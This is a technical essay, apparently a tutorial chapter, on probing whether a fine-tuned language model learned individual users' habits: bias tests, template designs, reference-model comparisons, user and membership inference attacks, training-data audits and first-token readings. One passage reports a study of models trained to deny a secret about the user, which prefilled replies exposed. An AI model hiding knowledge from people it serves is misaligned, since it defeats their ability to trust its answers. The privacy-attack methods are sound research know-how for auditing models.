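For this, the researchers took short biographies of professors and nurses from a dataset called Bias-in-Bios. They asked Qwen3 models for each person's profession and recorded the log-odds of "professor" against "nurse". Then they swapped the gendered words in each biography and compared the result with that for a matched paraphrase:

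$$y_i^{\text{swap}} - y_i^{\text{para}} = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y$ is the log-odds of "professor", $d_i$ is +1 for a swap from male to female and −1 for the opposite swap, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the effect of any other differences. The coefficient $\beta$ is the average shift towards "professor" when a biography is changed from male to female. Rewording that raises the log-odds for some biographies and lowers them for others mostly averages out.

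The estimate was about −0.5 for both the 8-billion and the 32-billion-parameter model, and chance could not plausibly explain it. A shift of −0.5 would lower the probability of "professor" from 0.50 to 0.38. But for most biographies, the models gave probabilities very close to 0 or 1. The log-odds had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, and at a log-odds of 15 the probability is 0.9999997, so subtracting 0.5 barely changes it.

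The larger model consequently changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often after a gender swap than after a paraphrase. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the difference for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.3 points and not significant, although JSD and the regression still detected the effect easily. A researcher who counted only changed answers could have concluded that this model had no gender bias in the task.

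### Is the test too strict?

A paraphrase may change a prompt's meaning. In a medical description, replacing one word can make a symptom sound worse or a patient less reliable. Such changes make the baseline larger, so a real effect of gender must also be larger for the test to detect it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. When annotators checked the paraphrases that Chataigner and colleagues had generated, they agreed well about formal rewriting but poorly about synonyms. They disagreed mostly about whether a sentence sounded natural, but also about meaning.

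*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much the wording of a prompt matters. Two models rewrote complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, with instructions to preserve every fact. The styles were meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education levels and social status. Three AI systems then decided what each complainant should receive. In a separate check, Claude Opus 5.5 found that 3.3% of the rewrites contained a factual change that could matter, while GPT-5.2 found such changes in 11.7%, and the two agreed poorly about which rewrites these were.

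Excluding the flagged rewrites only lowered the rate at which GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint from 5.0% to 4.7%. Changed facts therefore seem to explain little of that model's sensitivity to wording, although the two checkers often disagreed and may both have missed some changed facts.

Researchers can also vary a prompt's wording without having a model paraphrase it. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) warns that model-written paraphrases can introduce the paraphrasing model's own biases. It instead combines three headers, three sets of instructions, three endings and two orders to make 54 versions of each prompt. The text of the test item stays the same, so its meaning is less likely to change.

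Failing to find an effect is also different from showing that there is none. The MedPerturb analysis used 100 descriptions, too few to rule out modest effects. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, make the same point about classifiers trained on hidden states. If the sample is small or few texts mention the attribute, a weak result should be treated as underpowered rather than as evidence that the model is unbiased.

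A confidence interval gives more information than a non-significant p-value. In Priest's test on 1,000 new complaints, every difference between groups in how often they received money was within 0.5 percentage points, and the confidence intervals excluded differences of 1 point or more, which is evidence that the differences are small. However, the 1-point limit was chosen after the results were in, and a smaller difference could still matter.

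For a user probe, the most serious objection is that the paired test ignores whether an edit consistently favours the same answer. Suppose rewording the prompt raises the log-odds of "email" by 0.5 in half of all situations and lowers them by 0.5 in the other half, while changing Anna's name to Bogdan's raises them by 0.5 every time. Rewording then has no effect on average, while the name change always favours "email". But if the probabilities start near 0.50, the JSD is about the same for both edits, so the paired test would find no difference between them.

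Yang and colleagues reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people. In the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 relative to a white man of 60. None of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, but the researchers made this comparison using only unsigned measures, which ignore the direction of a shift. The effects of random rewording would tend to average out over 70 decisions, but the shift of 1.00 remained after averaging. The comparison therefore leaves open whether the demographic changes moved the answers more consistently in one direction than rewording did.

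Consistent and inconsistent shifts can also differ greatly in size. In the complaints study, the differences between groups were at most half a percentage point, but two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the group average, but each one still adds to the rate of disagreement. Both figures are worth reporting, because a complainant can lose money over a choice of words even when the group averages are close.

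A signed test can mislead in the other direction by making a tiny shift look large. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one field of a simulated survey respondent's profile, such as gender or education. A common effect size for such pairs of profiles divides the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts. If the model's output shifts by nearly the same tiny amount for every respondent, the standard deviation is also tiny and the effect size is huge. An average shift of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives an effect size of 2, so researchers should report the average shift too.

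### Crossing users with templates

The engineer can deal with wording and consistency together by putting every user into every template. Let $y_{ut}$ be the log-odds of an answer for user $u$ in template $t$. We can divide it into five parts:

$$y_{ut} = \mu + a_u + b_t + c_{ut} + e_{ut}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and the user effect $a_u$ is how far a user differs from that average over all templates. The template effect $b_t$ is how much a template raises or lowers the answer for everyone. The interaction $c_{ut}$ is what a particular combination of user and template adds beyond their separate effects, and $e_{ut}$ is the noise in the request.

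Suppose the engineer tries three templates with Anna, Bogdan and their colleague Marek, scoring "deploy" directly where it is missing from a list. These are the log-odds:

| Template | Anna | Bogdan | Marek | Anna minus Bogdan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User: {name}. Time: 14:00. First action: | −1.15 | −3.50 | −3.90 | 2.35 |
| Time: 14:00. User: {name}. First action: | −1.35 | −3.40 | −4.10 | 2.05 |
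| At 14:00, {name} starts with | −2.30 | −3.30 | −4.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | −1.60 | −3.40 | −4.00 | 1.80 |

The overall average is −3.00, so Anna's user effect is 1.40. The last template averages −3.20, so its template effect is −0.20. If only these two effects mattered, Anna's value in that template would be −3.00 + 1.40 − 0.20 = −1.80. Her actual value is −2.30, so the interaction is −0.50 (apart from noise).

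Subtracting Bogdan's value from Anna's in the same template removes the template effect but not the interaction between user and template, which is why the gap varies from 1.00 to 2.35. In all three templates, Anna is more likely to deploy, although the original log format exaggerates the difference. For "email", the gaps in the same three templates might be −0.37, 0.11 and 0.20. They average −0.02, so the difference in the first template would be almost entirely interaction.

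Three templates are too few for a precise estimate. The gaps for "deploy" have a standard deviation of 0.71, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 3.56 for the average gap. Ten templates with the same average and spread would narrow it to about 1.3 to 2.3. These intervals treat the templates as a random sample of possible wordings, so ten near-copies of one sentence would make the result look more certain than it is.

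Sending more requests with the same three templates would hardly help. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, explains this with a formula that divides each source of variation by the number of times the design samples it. For the gap between two users, with $T$ templates and $R$ pairs of requests per template, it becomes

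$$\text{Var}(\text{average gap}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{wording}}^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{TR}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{wording}}$ is how much the true gap varies between templates and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the noise in one pair of requests. Raising $R$ reduces only the second term. Confidence intervals that ignore wording therefore become narrower with more data without becoming more accurate, and in Messing's simulations they contained the true value less and less often.

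Wording is sometimes only a small source of error. It accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in a safety benchmark that Messing analysed, where the choice of model to judge the answers mattered far more. In the exam-style test MMLU, wording accounted for 2.7%. Messing recommends running a small pilot that varies everything that might matter, then using the remaining requests to vary whichever factor changes the results most.

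The closest study to a probe that crosses users with prompt templates found much larger wording effects. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open-weight models, using five personas in place of users. They combined each persona with five versions each of its wording, the instructions, the question and the answer symbols (such as 1–5 or A–E), which made 625 prompts per persona for every question. They read the answers from next-token probabilities. In most models, changing the instructions or symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the question did.

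For many questions, the four wording components together explained more of the variation than the personas did. This comparison favors wording a little, because it sets the sum of four components against one. If all five mattered equally, wording would account for 80% of the explained variation. The study also left much of the variation unexplained, which Schwager and colleagues attribute to interactions. If those interactions involve the personas, a persona's effect depends on the prompt, and no single template can measure it.

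Estimating the interaction requires the same template for every user. In the complaints study, each model instead wrote one separate version of a complaint for each persona. For Jev, persona effects shared by both sets of rewrites accounted for 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. Another 39% could have come from the wording of individual rewrites or from persona effects that appeared in only one set, which the design couldn't separate. The engineer doesn't have this problem, because only the name changes within a template. If she sends each prompt several times, she can also use the spread of the repeats to separate the interaction from random noise.

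With a whole office of users, she can fit all the parts at once in a mixed-effects model, which treats the users and templates as samples from larger groups. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) used such a model to study how user profiles affect answers, with random deviations for individual questions. Estimating how much users vary requires a reasonable number of them. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots respond to emotionally attached users, tested four personas. Differences between personas accounted for only about 3% of the random variation, but the study did not conclude that personas make no difference, partly because it tested so few.

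The engineer could get enough templates by combining two field orders, three labels for the time and two labels for the action, which makes 12. She should also run the invented names through all 12, because how much their gaps vary between templates shows how much interaction to expect from names alone.

An interaction may reflect a real property of the model, which trained on lines in one format and may connect Anna with "deploy" mainly in that format. If the office software will always use the original template, the relevant figure is the gap of 2.35, not the average of 1.80, which describes prompts that nobody will send. If people will ask about Anna in their own words, the average and its spread better indicate what the model will predict.

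## Showing that the difference came from training on the user's data

The model gives "deploy" a higher probability for Anna than for Bogdan across repeated requests and several templates, but this difference may predate its training on the office log. Pretraining text could have linked "Anna" more closely with software work than "Bogdan", and probing only the finished model can't show when the link arose. The simplest check is to send the same prompts to a reference model, a comparable model that has not been trained on the user's data. The engineer can use the pretrained model she started from.

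### Subtracting the difference that was already there

Suppose the original model gives "deploy" a probability of 0.04 for Anna and 0.02 for Bogdan at 14:00:

| | Anna | Bogdan | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.24 | ≤ 0.03 | ≥ 2.32 |
| Change in log-odds | 2.03 | ≤ 0.42 | ≥ 1.61 |

The quantity in the bottom right corner is a difference of differences. With $L$ for the log-odds of "deploy", it is

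$$D = \left(L_A^{\text{after}} - L_B^{\text{after}}\right) - \left(L_A^{\text{before}} - L_B^{\text{before}}\right)$$

Fine-tuning added at least 1.61 to the gap, and the other 0.71 was there before.

The calculation uses log-odds because a gap in probability can grow even when training affects both users equally. If fine-tuning had raised the log-odds of "deploy" by 2.03 for everyone, Bogdan's probability would have risen from 0.02 to 0.13. The gap in probability would have grown from 2 percentage points to 11, while the gap in log-odds would have stayed at 0.71.

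Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Lesci, Meister and colleagues used it in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) to estimate how much training on a passage improves a model's prediction of that passage. They compared the change in prediction quality for passages in the training data with the change for held-out passages over the same period. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed equally, on average, if neither had been in the training data ("parallel trends"), and that training on a passage has no effect before it happens ("no anticipation").

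Bogdan is a poor comparison under the first assumption, because the log contains his lines too. The 1.61 measures how much the log changed the gap between them, but not how much of that change came from Anna's lines. Invented names are a better comparison. If 20 of them average 0.03 both before and after fine-tuning, the log raised Anna's log-odds by about 2.03 more than theirs. The second assumption fails if the reference model has already seen the log. A company that retrains every month and uses last month's model as its reference would subtract most of the effect it wants to measure.

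The reference model also helps to interpret the result for "Anne", the similar name for which the fine-tuned model gives "deploy" a probability of 0.05. If the reference model also gave 0.05 for Anne, the difference between Anne and the generic subject came from pretraining, and the engineer can reasonably subtract it from Anna's score. If the reference model gave 0.02, fine-tuning raised the probability. A smaller rise for names unlike Anna's would then suggest that the fine-tuned model had come to associate part of Anna's habit with Anne.

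One weakness is that the original model hasn't learned the log's format. After "First action:" it might put most of its probability on words such as "Check" or "The", so its coverage of the logged actions would be low. A reference model that has learned the format but not the users would be better, but this requires more training.

Without a reference model for comparison, a model's correct prediction of something only one person wrote is weak evidence that it learned from that person's data. In *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models*, Inan, Ramadan and colleagues (2021) looked for fragments that occurred in only one user's Reddit posts and that a model predicted correctly from the preceding text. A small GPT-2-type model fine-tuned on posts by 1.3 million users correctly predicted 333,099 such fragments, but the public model it started from had already predicted 115,920 before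 fine-tuning. Many fragments were pieces of words, and a model can also copy text from earlier in the post.

### User inference attacks

Privacy researchers have used reference models to find out whether someone trained a model on a particular person's data at all. In the attack that Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, introduced for language models, the attacker has a few texts by the person, which need not be in the training data. For each text $x_i$, the attacker compares its probability under the fine-tuned model $p_\theta$ with its probability under a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, then averages over all $m$ texts:

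$$\hat{T} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln \frac{p_\theta(x_i)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_i)}$$

A generic text is probable under both models, so the ratio of their probabilities removes much of the difference between texts that are easy to predict and texts that are hard to predict. A high average ratio across a person's texts suggests that their data was in the training set.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a small open model, on some users' texts and left out other users' texts. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random user from the training data scores higher than a random user outside it. Random guessing gives 50%.

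| Dataset | What counts as a user | Users | Median texts per user | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | Sender's address | 136 | 279 | 88% |
| CC News | News website | 2,839 | 87 | 66% |
| Reddit comments | Username | 5,194 | 144 | 56% |

Averaging over more texts helped. With one article per website, the AUROC on CC News was 62.0%, and with 50 it was 68.1%.

The easiest users to detect were those who supplied a large share of the data or whose writing was distinctive. Kandpal and colleagues derived both conditions for an idealised case in which the fine-tuned model matches the training data perfectly and the reference model matches everyone else's data. The expected score $\bar{T}$ then satisfies

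$$\ln \alpha_u + \text{KL}(D_u \| D_{-u}) < \bar{T} \le \alpha_u\, \chi^2(D_u \| D_{-u})$$

where $\alpha_u$ is the user's share of the data, $D_u$ is the distribution of their texts, $D_{-u}$ is that of everyone else's, and $\chi^2$ is another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Experiments agreed. Inserting the same ten tokens into all of a Reddit user's texts, much like an email signature, raised the AUROC from 56% to 65%. On CC News, cutting such users from 100 documents to five lowered it from 77% to nearly chance.

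In the office log, each of Anna's lines contains "User: Anna". If the engineer scored whole lines, the fine-tuned model could give them a higher probability than the reference model does just because it had learned that "Anna" often follows "User:". The attack would then detect that Anna was in the log even if the model had learned nothing about what she does. To measure her habit, the engineer should score only the tokens after "First action:".

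A high AUROC also doesn't justify confident claims about one person. On the Enron emails, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the users outside the training data correctly flagged only 4.4% of those in it. That figure is rough because the dataset has few senders.

Later attacks examine individual tokens instead of averaging over whole texts. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) use only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. At those positions, they divide the total rise in the correct tokens' logprobs since pretraining by the total fall. This works because training can raise a correct token's probability without making it the top prediction. For example, whenever Anna deploys first, the model's top prediction is "email", but training has still raised the probability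 of "deploy".

How many training texts the method detects depends heavily on how the engineer fine-tunes the model. With full fine-tuning of GPT-2 on news articles, the method caught 82.6% of the training texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 1.5% with LoRA. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 99.0% with full fine-tuning and 17.6% with LoRA. Results from a fully fine-tuned model therefore may not carry over to one trained with LoRA. A model trained with LoRA may still learn about users, since these tests measured detection of exact training texts rather than habits.

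### What an audit of training data can guarantee

The main difficulty for an outsider is establishing how high a score would be if the model hadn't been trained on the data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that this is impossible for a large commercial model, because outsiders can't retrain it and don't know what else was in its training data. Comparing an article that may have been in the training data with articles published after training ended doesn't solve the problem, because the newer articles mention newer events and may be harder for the model to predict for that reason alone.

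Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, published in November 2026, state conditions under which such comparisons do give guarantees. Their method combines several measures of how well the model predicts a document into one score. It then compares this score with the scores of $n$ similar documents that are known not to be in the training data:

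$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of comparison documents that score at least as high}}{n + 1}$$

With 99 comparison documents, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. If the auditor fixes the scoring rule beforehand and the scores are exchangeable, a document that was not in the training data has at most a 5% chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less. Exchangeability means that if the suspect document was not in the training data, swapping its score with a comparison document's would leave the joint distribution of the scores unchanged.

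The framework also includes a permutation test of whether a whole collection differs from the comparison documents, and it uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to list suspicious documents. Niu and colleagues prove that the procedure still limits false discoveries even though all the p-values depend on the same comparison documents. If the scores are only approximately exchangeable, each error limit rises by at most $\delta$, the total variation distance between the actual distribution of the scores and an exchangeable one.

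An auditor usually can't measure $\delta$, and a poor choice of comparison documents can invalidate the guarantee. In a test on medical questions and answers, using too many long answers for comparison raised the share of false discoveries above the 10% target when only a tenth of the collection was training data.

Detecting that a collection was used for training is easier than identifying which of its documents were used. On synthetic educational texts, when half of a collection was training data, the collection test detected its use at least 96.7% of the time, but the list of suspicious documents contained less than a third of the training documents.

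The engineer already knows that Anna's lines were in the training data, so she doesn't need this audit. But she can calculate a p-value the same way, using as the score how much fine-tuning changed the log-odds of "deploy". If she had left 99 randomly chosen employees out of the log, she could count how many of them had a change at least as large as Anna's. If she had left out only contractors, they would not be exchangeable with Anna, because the model might respond differently to their names or addresses.

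### Retraining with an altered log

Someone who controls the training can change the log, train the model again and see what happens to the gap. Four changes test different explanations:

| Change to the log | Expected result if Anna's lines caused the gap | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the names across lines | The gap nearly disappears | The names' own associations, token counts and numbers of lines |
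| Remove Anna's lines | Anna's result becomes like an invented name's | Inference from colleagues or similar names |
| Swap Anna's and Bogdan's names | The gap changes sign | A fixed preference attached to the names |
| Plant a user with a known habit | The planted habit appears in the probabilities | A probe that is too weak to detect such a habit |

The engineer shuffles the labels by randomly reassigning the names while keeping each time with its action. Every name keeps its number of lines and every action its overall frequency, but the names no longer indicate who did what. She should repeat this, because one shuffle can give Anna many deploys by luck. If she makes 19 shuffled logs and the real log produces a larger gap than all of them, the p-value is 1/20. The models trained on shuffled logs have also learned the log's format, so they are better reference models than the original model.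 Shuffling doesn't show whose lines caused the gap, which could come from several colleagues with names like Anna's who all deploy often.

Leaving Anna's data out of training tests directly whether that data caused the difference. The engineer must also remove other records of her work, such as a colleague's line about a release she made. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that never trained on the *Harry Potter* books. It would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than an equally plausible name, because so many other texts discuss him.

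Removing one user at a time would require training a new model for each user. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes a method for documents that needs fewer models. It trains a set of models on random subsets of the data and compares those that had a given document with those that didn't. If the engineer trained 20 models, each on data from a random half of the office, about ten would include any given person, so the same 20 models could be used to test everyone. Several models are necessary because training is partly random, and two runs on the same log can give different gaps. Lesci and colleagues point out that averages over several models describe what a kind of model tends to learn, rather than what one particular model learned.

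Swapping names separates the effect of the lines from the effect of the names. Let $h$ be the part of the gap that follows the lines and $n$ the part that stays with the names. If the two parts simply add up, then

$$g_{\text{original}} = n + h, \qquad g_{\text{swapped}} = n - h$$

where both gaps are the log-odds after "Anna" minus those after "Bogdan". Suppose that the original gap is 2.35 when the engineer scores "deploy" directly, and that it is −1.65 after the swap. Then $h$ is 2.00 and $n$ is 0.35. The difference of differences would have credited the log with only 2.35 − 0.71 = 1.64, because it assumes that the initial gap of 0.71 lasts through training. In this example, training removed about half of it. The swap also exchanges how many lines each name has, so $h$ includes any effect of unequal data.

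Random identifiers have few associations from earlier training to separate from what the model learned about a user. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that these identifiers raised accuracy on tweets by 4.1 points for users whose tweets were at least 80% positive or at least 80% negative, compared with 2.4 points for users in general. We would expect the larger gain if the model had learned users' habits, because these users had stronger ones.

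A planted user is most useful when the probe finds nothing for a real user. Suppose the engineer adds invented colleagues who deploy first in a quarter of their lines, some with 40 lines, some with 400 and some with 4,000. If the probe detects the habit at 400 lines but not at 40, finding no habit for Bogdan, who has 40 lines, is only weak evidence that he lacks it.

Planting can also provide proof without any comparison users. The engineer lists 100 equally plausible rare actions, picks one at random and gives it to the planted user. After training, she ranks all 100 by their probability after that user's name. Zhang and colleagues show that if the model's training was independent of her choice, the chosen action has at most a $k/100$ chance of ranking among the top $k$, and so at most a 1% chance of ranking first. This works even if another company trains the model, because the engineer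 knows how she made the random choice. The planted lines must not influence any other training text.

### Testing the probe on models with a known secret

The engineer can also test her templates on published models that were trained to know a particular fact about the user. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned some versions of Gemma 2 9B to behave as if the user were a woman and others as if the user were a man. The training set had 500 questions about topics such as health, with answers that suited one gender but never stated it. Other examples taught the models to deny knowing the user's gender.

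The researchers first checked that the fine-tuned models had learned the user's gender. On new two-choice questions whose answers depended on it, these models scored far better than the original model, which scored near chance. They did about as well as the original model did when the prompt stated the gender.

When asked directly, the models denied knowing the gender. But when the researchers started the reply with words like "My secret is:", a second, smaller model identified the gender from the continuations more than 90% of the time. A probe that ended with a direct question could therefore have missed knowledge that a partly written reply revealed.

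To use these models for a next-token probe, the engineer could end a template with "The user is a" and compare the log-odds of "woman" against "man" in the two versions and in the original model. With a good template, the log-odds in the two versions should shift in opposite directions from the original's. Each model learned one gender for all users, so this test can't show whether a model distinguishes users by name. To test that, the engineer needs to plant users in her own log.

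Planted knowledge can be too easy to find. In an earlier draft of the study, the researchers trained these models without mixing in unrelated conversations, which biased the models' internal activity towards the secret. They later added ten times as many unrelated examples. Planted colleagues should likewise be a small part of an ordinary log.

### Comparing the probabilities with the log

If the model learned Anna's habits from the log, its probabilities should resemble the frequencies in her lines. Training minimises the average negative logprob of what people did, and for any one prompt this average is lowest when the probabilities equal the frequencies in the log. The model's probabilities for Anna's deploys do equal those frequencies.

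*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses a general version of this comparison. It estimates each token's probability from what followed the longest matching stretch of text in the training data, then calculates the rank correlation between these estimates and the model's probabilities. In an office, this correlation could be high for everyone because they all use "email" often. A more specific test uses JSD to compare the model's distribution for Anna with the logged frequencies of each of the 41 people. If the model has learned about her in particular, her own frequencies should be the closest match or one of the closest.

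Even a perfect match doesn't show what kind of knowledge the model has. Suppose each line also has a date, so that no two of Anna's 14:00 lines are the same. A model could learn that she deploys about a quarter of the time, or it could memorise what she did on each date. These are the probabilities of "deploy" that three invented models might give:

| What the model learned | Dates when Anna deployed | Other dates in the log | Average over the log | Dates not in the log |
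|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general habit | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Individual lines | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

All three match the log on average. We can identify the memorised lines from the probabilities for individual dates, but we have to test the model on dates outside the log to tell whether it also learned the habit.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, define memorisation in a way that makes this distinction. They count a string as memorised once the model's loss on it falls below the lowest loss that a model reaches when the string is missing from its training data. The score is the size of the improvement relative to that lowest loss:

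$$\text{memorisation} = \frac{\text{best loss without the string} - \text{loss with it}}{\text{best loss without the string}}$$

For a line in which Anna deployed, a model that has learned only the general habit has a loss of $-\ln 0.24 = 1.43$ on the action. If training on the line lowers the loss to $-\ln 0.95 = 0.05$, the score is 0.96. To avoid retraining for every string, the researchers used unseen strings of similar frequency as substitutes.

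With a fixed loss threshold, the models appeared to memorise the most frequent strings first. The new measure reversed the order, because frequent strings share more patterns with the rest of the data and are easier to predict without memorising them. A low loss on Anna's most common action is therefore poor evidence that the model memorised her lines. The models also memorised some strings before they had learned the general pattern as well as they could, so the engineer should expect a mixture of memorisation and general learning.

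*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) divides a continuation's probability after its original opening by its probability without that opening. Text with low ratios was ordinary prose, while text with high ratios was often web addresses, unusual formatting or standard legal text. The ratio identifies text that is likely after any opening, but it wouldn't distinguish Anna's habit from her memorised lines, since both make "deploy" more probable after her name.

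### Trying situations the model has not seen

The cleanest test is to hold back a random sample of Anna's dates from training and probe the model on them afterwards. If the engineer held back the most recent month instead, a difference between old and new dates could come from a change in Anna's routine rather than from training.

Holding back single lines may not be enough if the log contains near-copies of them. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compared sequences that a model had learned in similar ways and found that the memorised ones shared many more eight-token stretches with the rest of the fine-tuning data. If the log records Anna's work at 14:00 and again at 14:01, the engineer should hold back both lines or, better, the whole day.

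Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that models learn more than individual texts. As fine-tuning went on, their model kept getting better at predicting new texts by people in the training data and worse at predicting texts by other people. The new texts could still share phrases or signatures with the training texts, so this result doesn't distinguish learning a person's habits from learning their stock phrases.

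A stricter test changes the question as well as the situation. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the results of individual flips of a biased coin, then asked the models about the bias. Distinguishing a coin that lands one way 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence, so no single training example could supply the answer. The models' absolute accuracy was low, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave a bias of 0.8 a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. This difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly.

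The engineer could also ask, "Who is more likely to release software after lunch, Anna or Bogdan?", with the names in both orders. If the fine-tuned model favours Anna more than the shuffled models do, it has learned something it can use outside the log's format. If it doesn't, it may still have learned her habit but show it only when the prompt looks like a log line. Testing it on held-out dates in the original format can show whether it learned the habit or only memorised lines.

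## Whether a difference in probability shows up in behaviour

In the office log, the action comes straight after "First action:", so if the software samples from the model's probabilities, the probability of "deploy" is how often the model will write it. A chat assistant's reply can run to hundreds of tokens, and the part that matters to the user may come late. If the company also runs an assistant that has each person's name in its instructions, comparing the first token's probabilities for Anna and Bogdan may not show whether they get equivalent replies.

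### When the first token disagrees with the answer

To find a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, researchers can compare the probabilities of the letters A, B and C as the first token of its reply, or let it write the reply and see which option it picks. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) used both methods in *My Answer is C*, with six chat models and 414 survey questions about public issues. The two methods gave different answers to 66.2% of the questions for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest.

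Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters can give a different answer from the one the model writes. One cause is low coverage, which means that the letters receive little of the total probability. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 as the first token, "C" 0.04 and "A" 0.02. The comparison selects C, but the model will usually write "Sure" and may then favour A. Refusals are another cause. The smallest Llama 2 declined to answer about half of the questions, but the comparison of letters still produced an answer for each one.

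A strict instruction to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch between the first token and the written answer in five of the six models. Adding a sample question that ended in "Answer: C" made the mismatch worse. With the sample, the first token of the largest Llama 2 favoured C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strict instruction, although its written answers were spread more evenly. A sample log line in a user probe could skew the first token in the same way.

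Averages can hide these disagreements. On the exam-style test MMLU, Mixtral's written answers differed from its first-token answers on 9.0% of questions, but their accuracy was nearly the same, at 66.3% and 65.9%. When the two disagree, the written answer seems more reliable. In *Look at the Text* (2024), written answers changed less than first-token answers when researchers altered the prompt, except in a Mistral model whose two sets of answers mostly matched.

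Newer models vary widely in how often they write their most probable answer. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), Qwen3-8B did so for 95–99% of items, but an OLMo model did so for as few as 58%. Part of that gap is technical. For example, the most probable first digit may not begin the most probable number. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reports that first-token probabilities closely tracked the results of repeated sampling on survey questions with fixed options, but it does not extend this conclusion to open-ended replies.

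Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison in *Survey Response Generation*, using 32 million simulated survey answers from ten models. Each prompt described a real survey participant and asked the model to predict that person's answer. Reading the first token predicted people's votes less accurately than making the model fill in a short form with one of the valid options. Poor predictions don't prove that the probabilities misrepresent the model's text, but the first-token answers were also unstable. When the researchers reordered or relabelled the options, the largest models' first-token answers had an agreement score of 0.27, compared with 0.74 for the form (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

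Starting the reply for the model helps only partly, and even when the top token is a valid letter, the answer may not be stable. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025), this method made the top token a valid letter at least 97% of the time for two models, but only 54–77% of the time for a third. When Ahnert and colleagues began the reply with "My answer is", the agreement score for the largest models rose only from 0.27 to 0.32.

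A difference between openings can also be irrelevant to what follows. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), a chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most probable opening token a probability of 0.995 on maths problems. Forcing it to start with the twentieth most probable token instead, with a probability of about 0.0000003, hardly changed how often it solved the problems. If "Sure" is more probable for Anna and "Certainly" for Bogdan, the rest of the reply may be just as good for both.

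The most worrying result for a user probe is that a model's choices and its output probabilities can disagree about which of two changes to a prompt has the larger effect. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had models choose among several candidates, then added a sentence to one candidate's profile and asked again. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B switched to that candidate when the added sentence was relevant but not when it was irrelevant. But when Rastogi forced a single-letter answer, the candidate's probability rose from 0.055 to 0.079 with the relevant sentence and to 0.089 with the irrelevant one.

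Across the study, the two readings agreed in direction on all six comparisons between relevant and irrelevant sentences, but pointed in opposite directions on four of the six comparisons between profiles. Rastogi tested three explanations and found no support for any of them. The engineer also changes one part of a prompt and measures the effect, so she can't assume that an error in the first-token reading cancels when she subtracts one user's reading from another's.

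### When the model reasons first

A reasoning model's first token does not indicate what answer the model will give. Rastogi's single-letter reading failed on all 425 prompts for such a model because every reply opened with the marker for a reasoning block. Karmakar and Chatterjee likewise note that the first-token confidence they measured is not the probability of the answer a model gives after reasoning.

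Let $u$ be the user, $x$ the rest of the prompt, $r$ a reasoning text and $y$ the final answer. The probability that the user gets $y$ is

$$P(y \mid x, u) = \sum_r P(r \mid x, u)\, P(y \mid x, u, r)$$

The user's name can affect the answer by changing which reasoning the model writes or what it concludes from the same reasoning. The answer's overall probability is a sum over all possible reasoning texts, which are too many to add up, but sampling replies gives an estimate.

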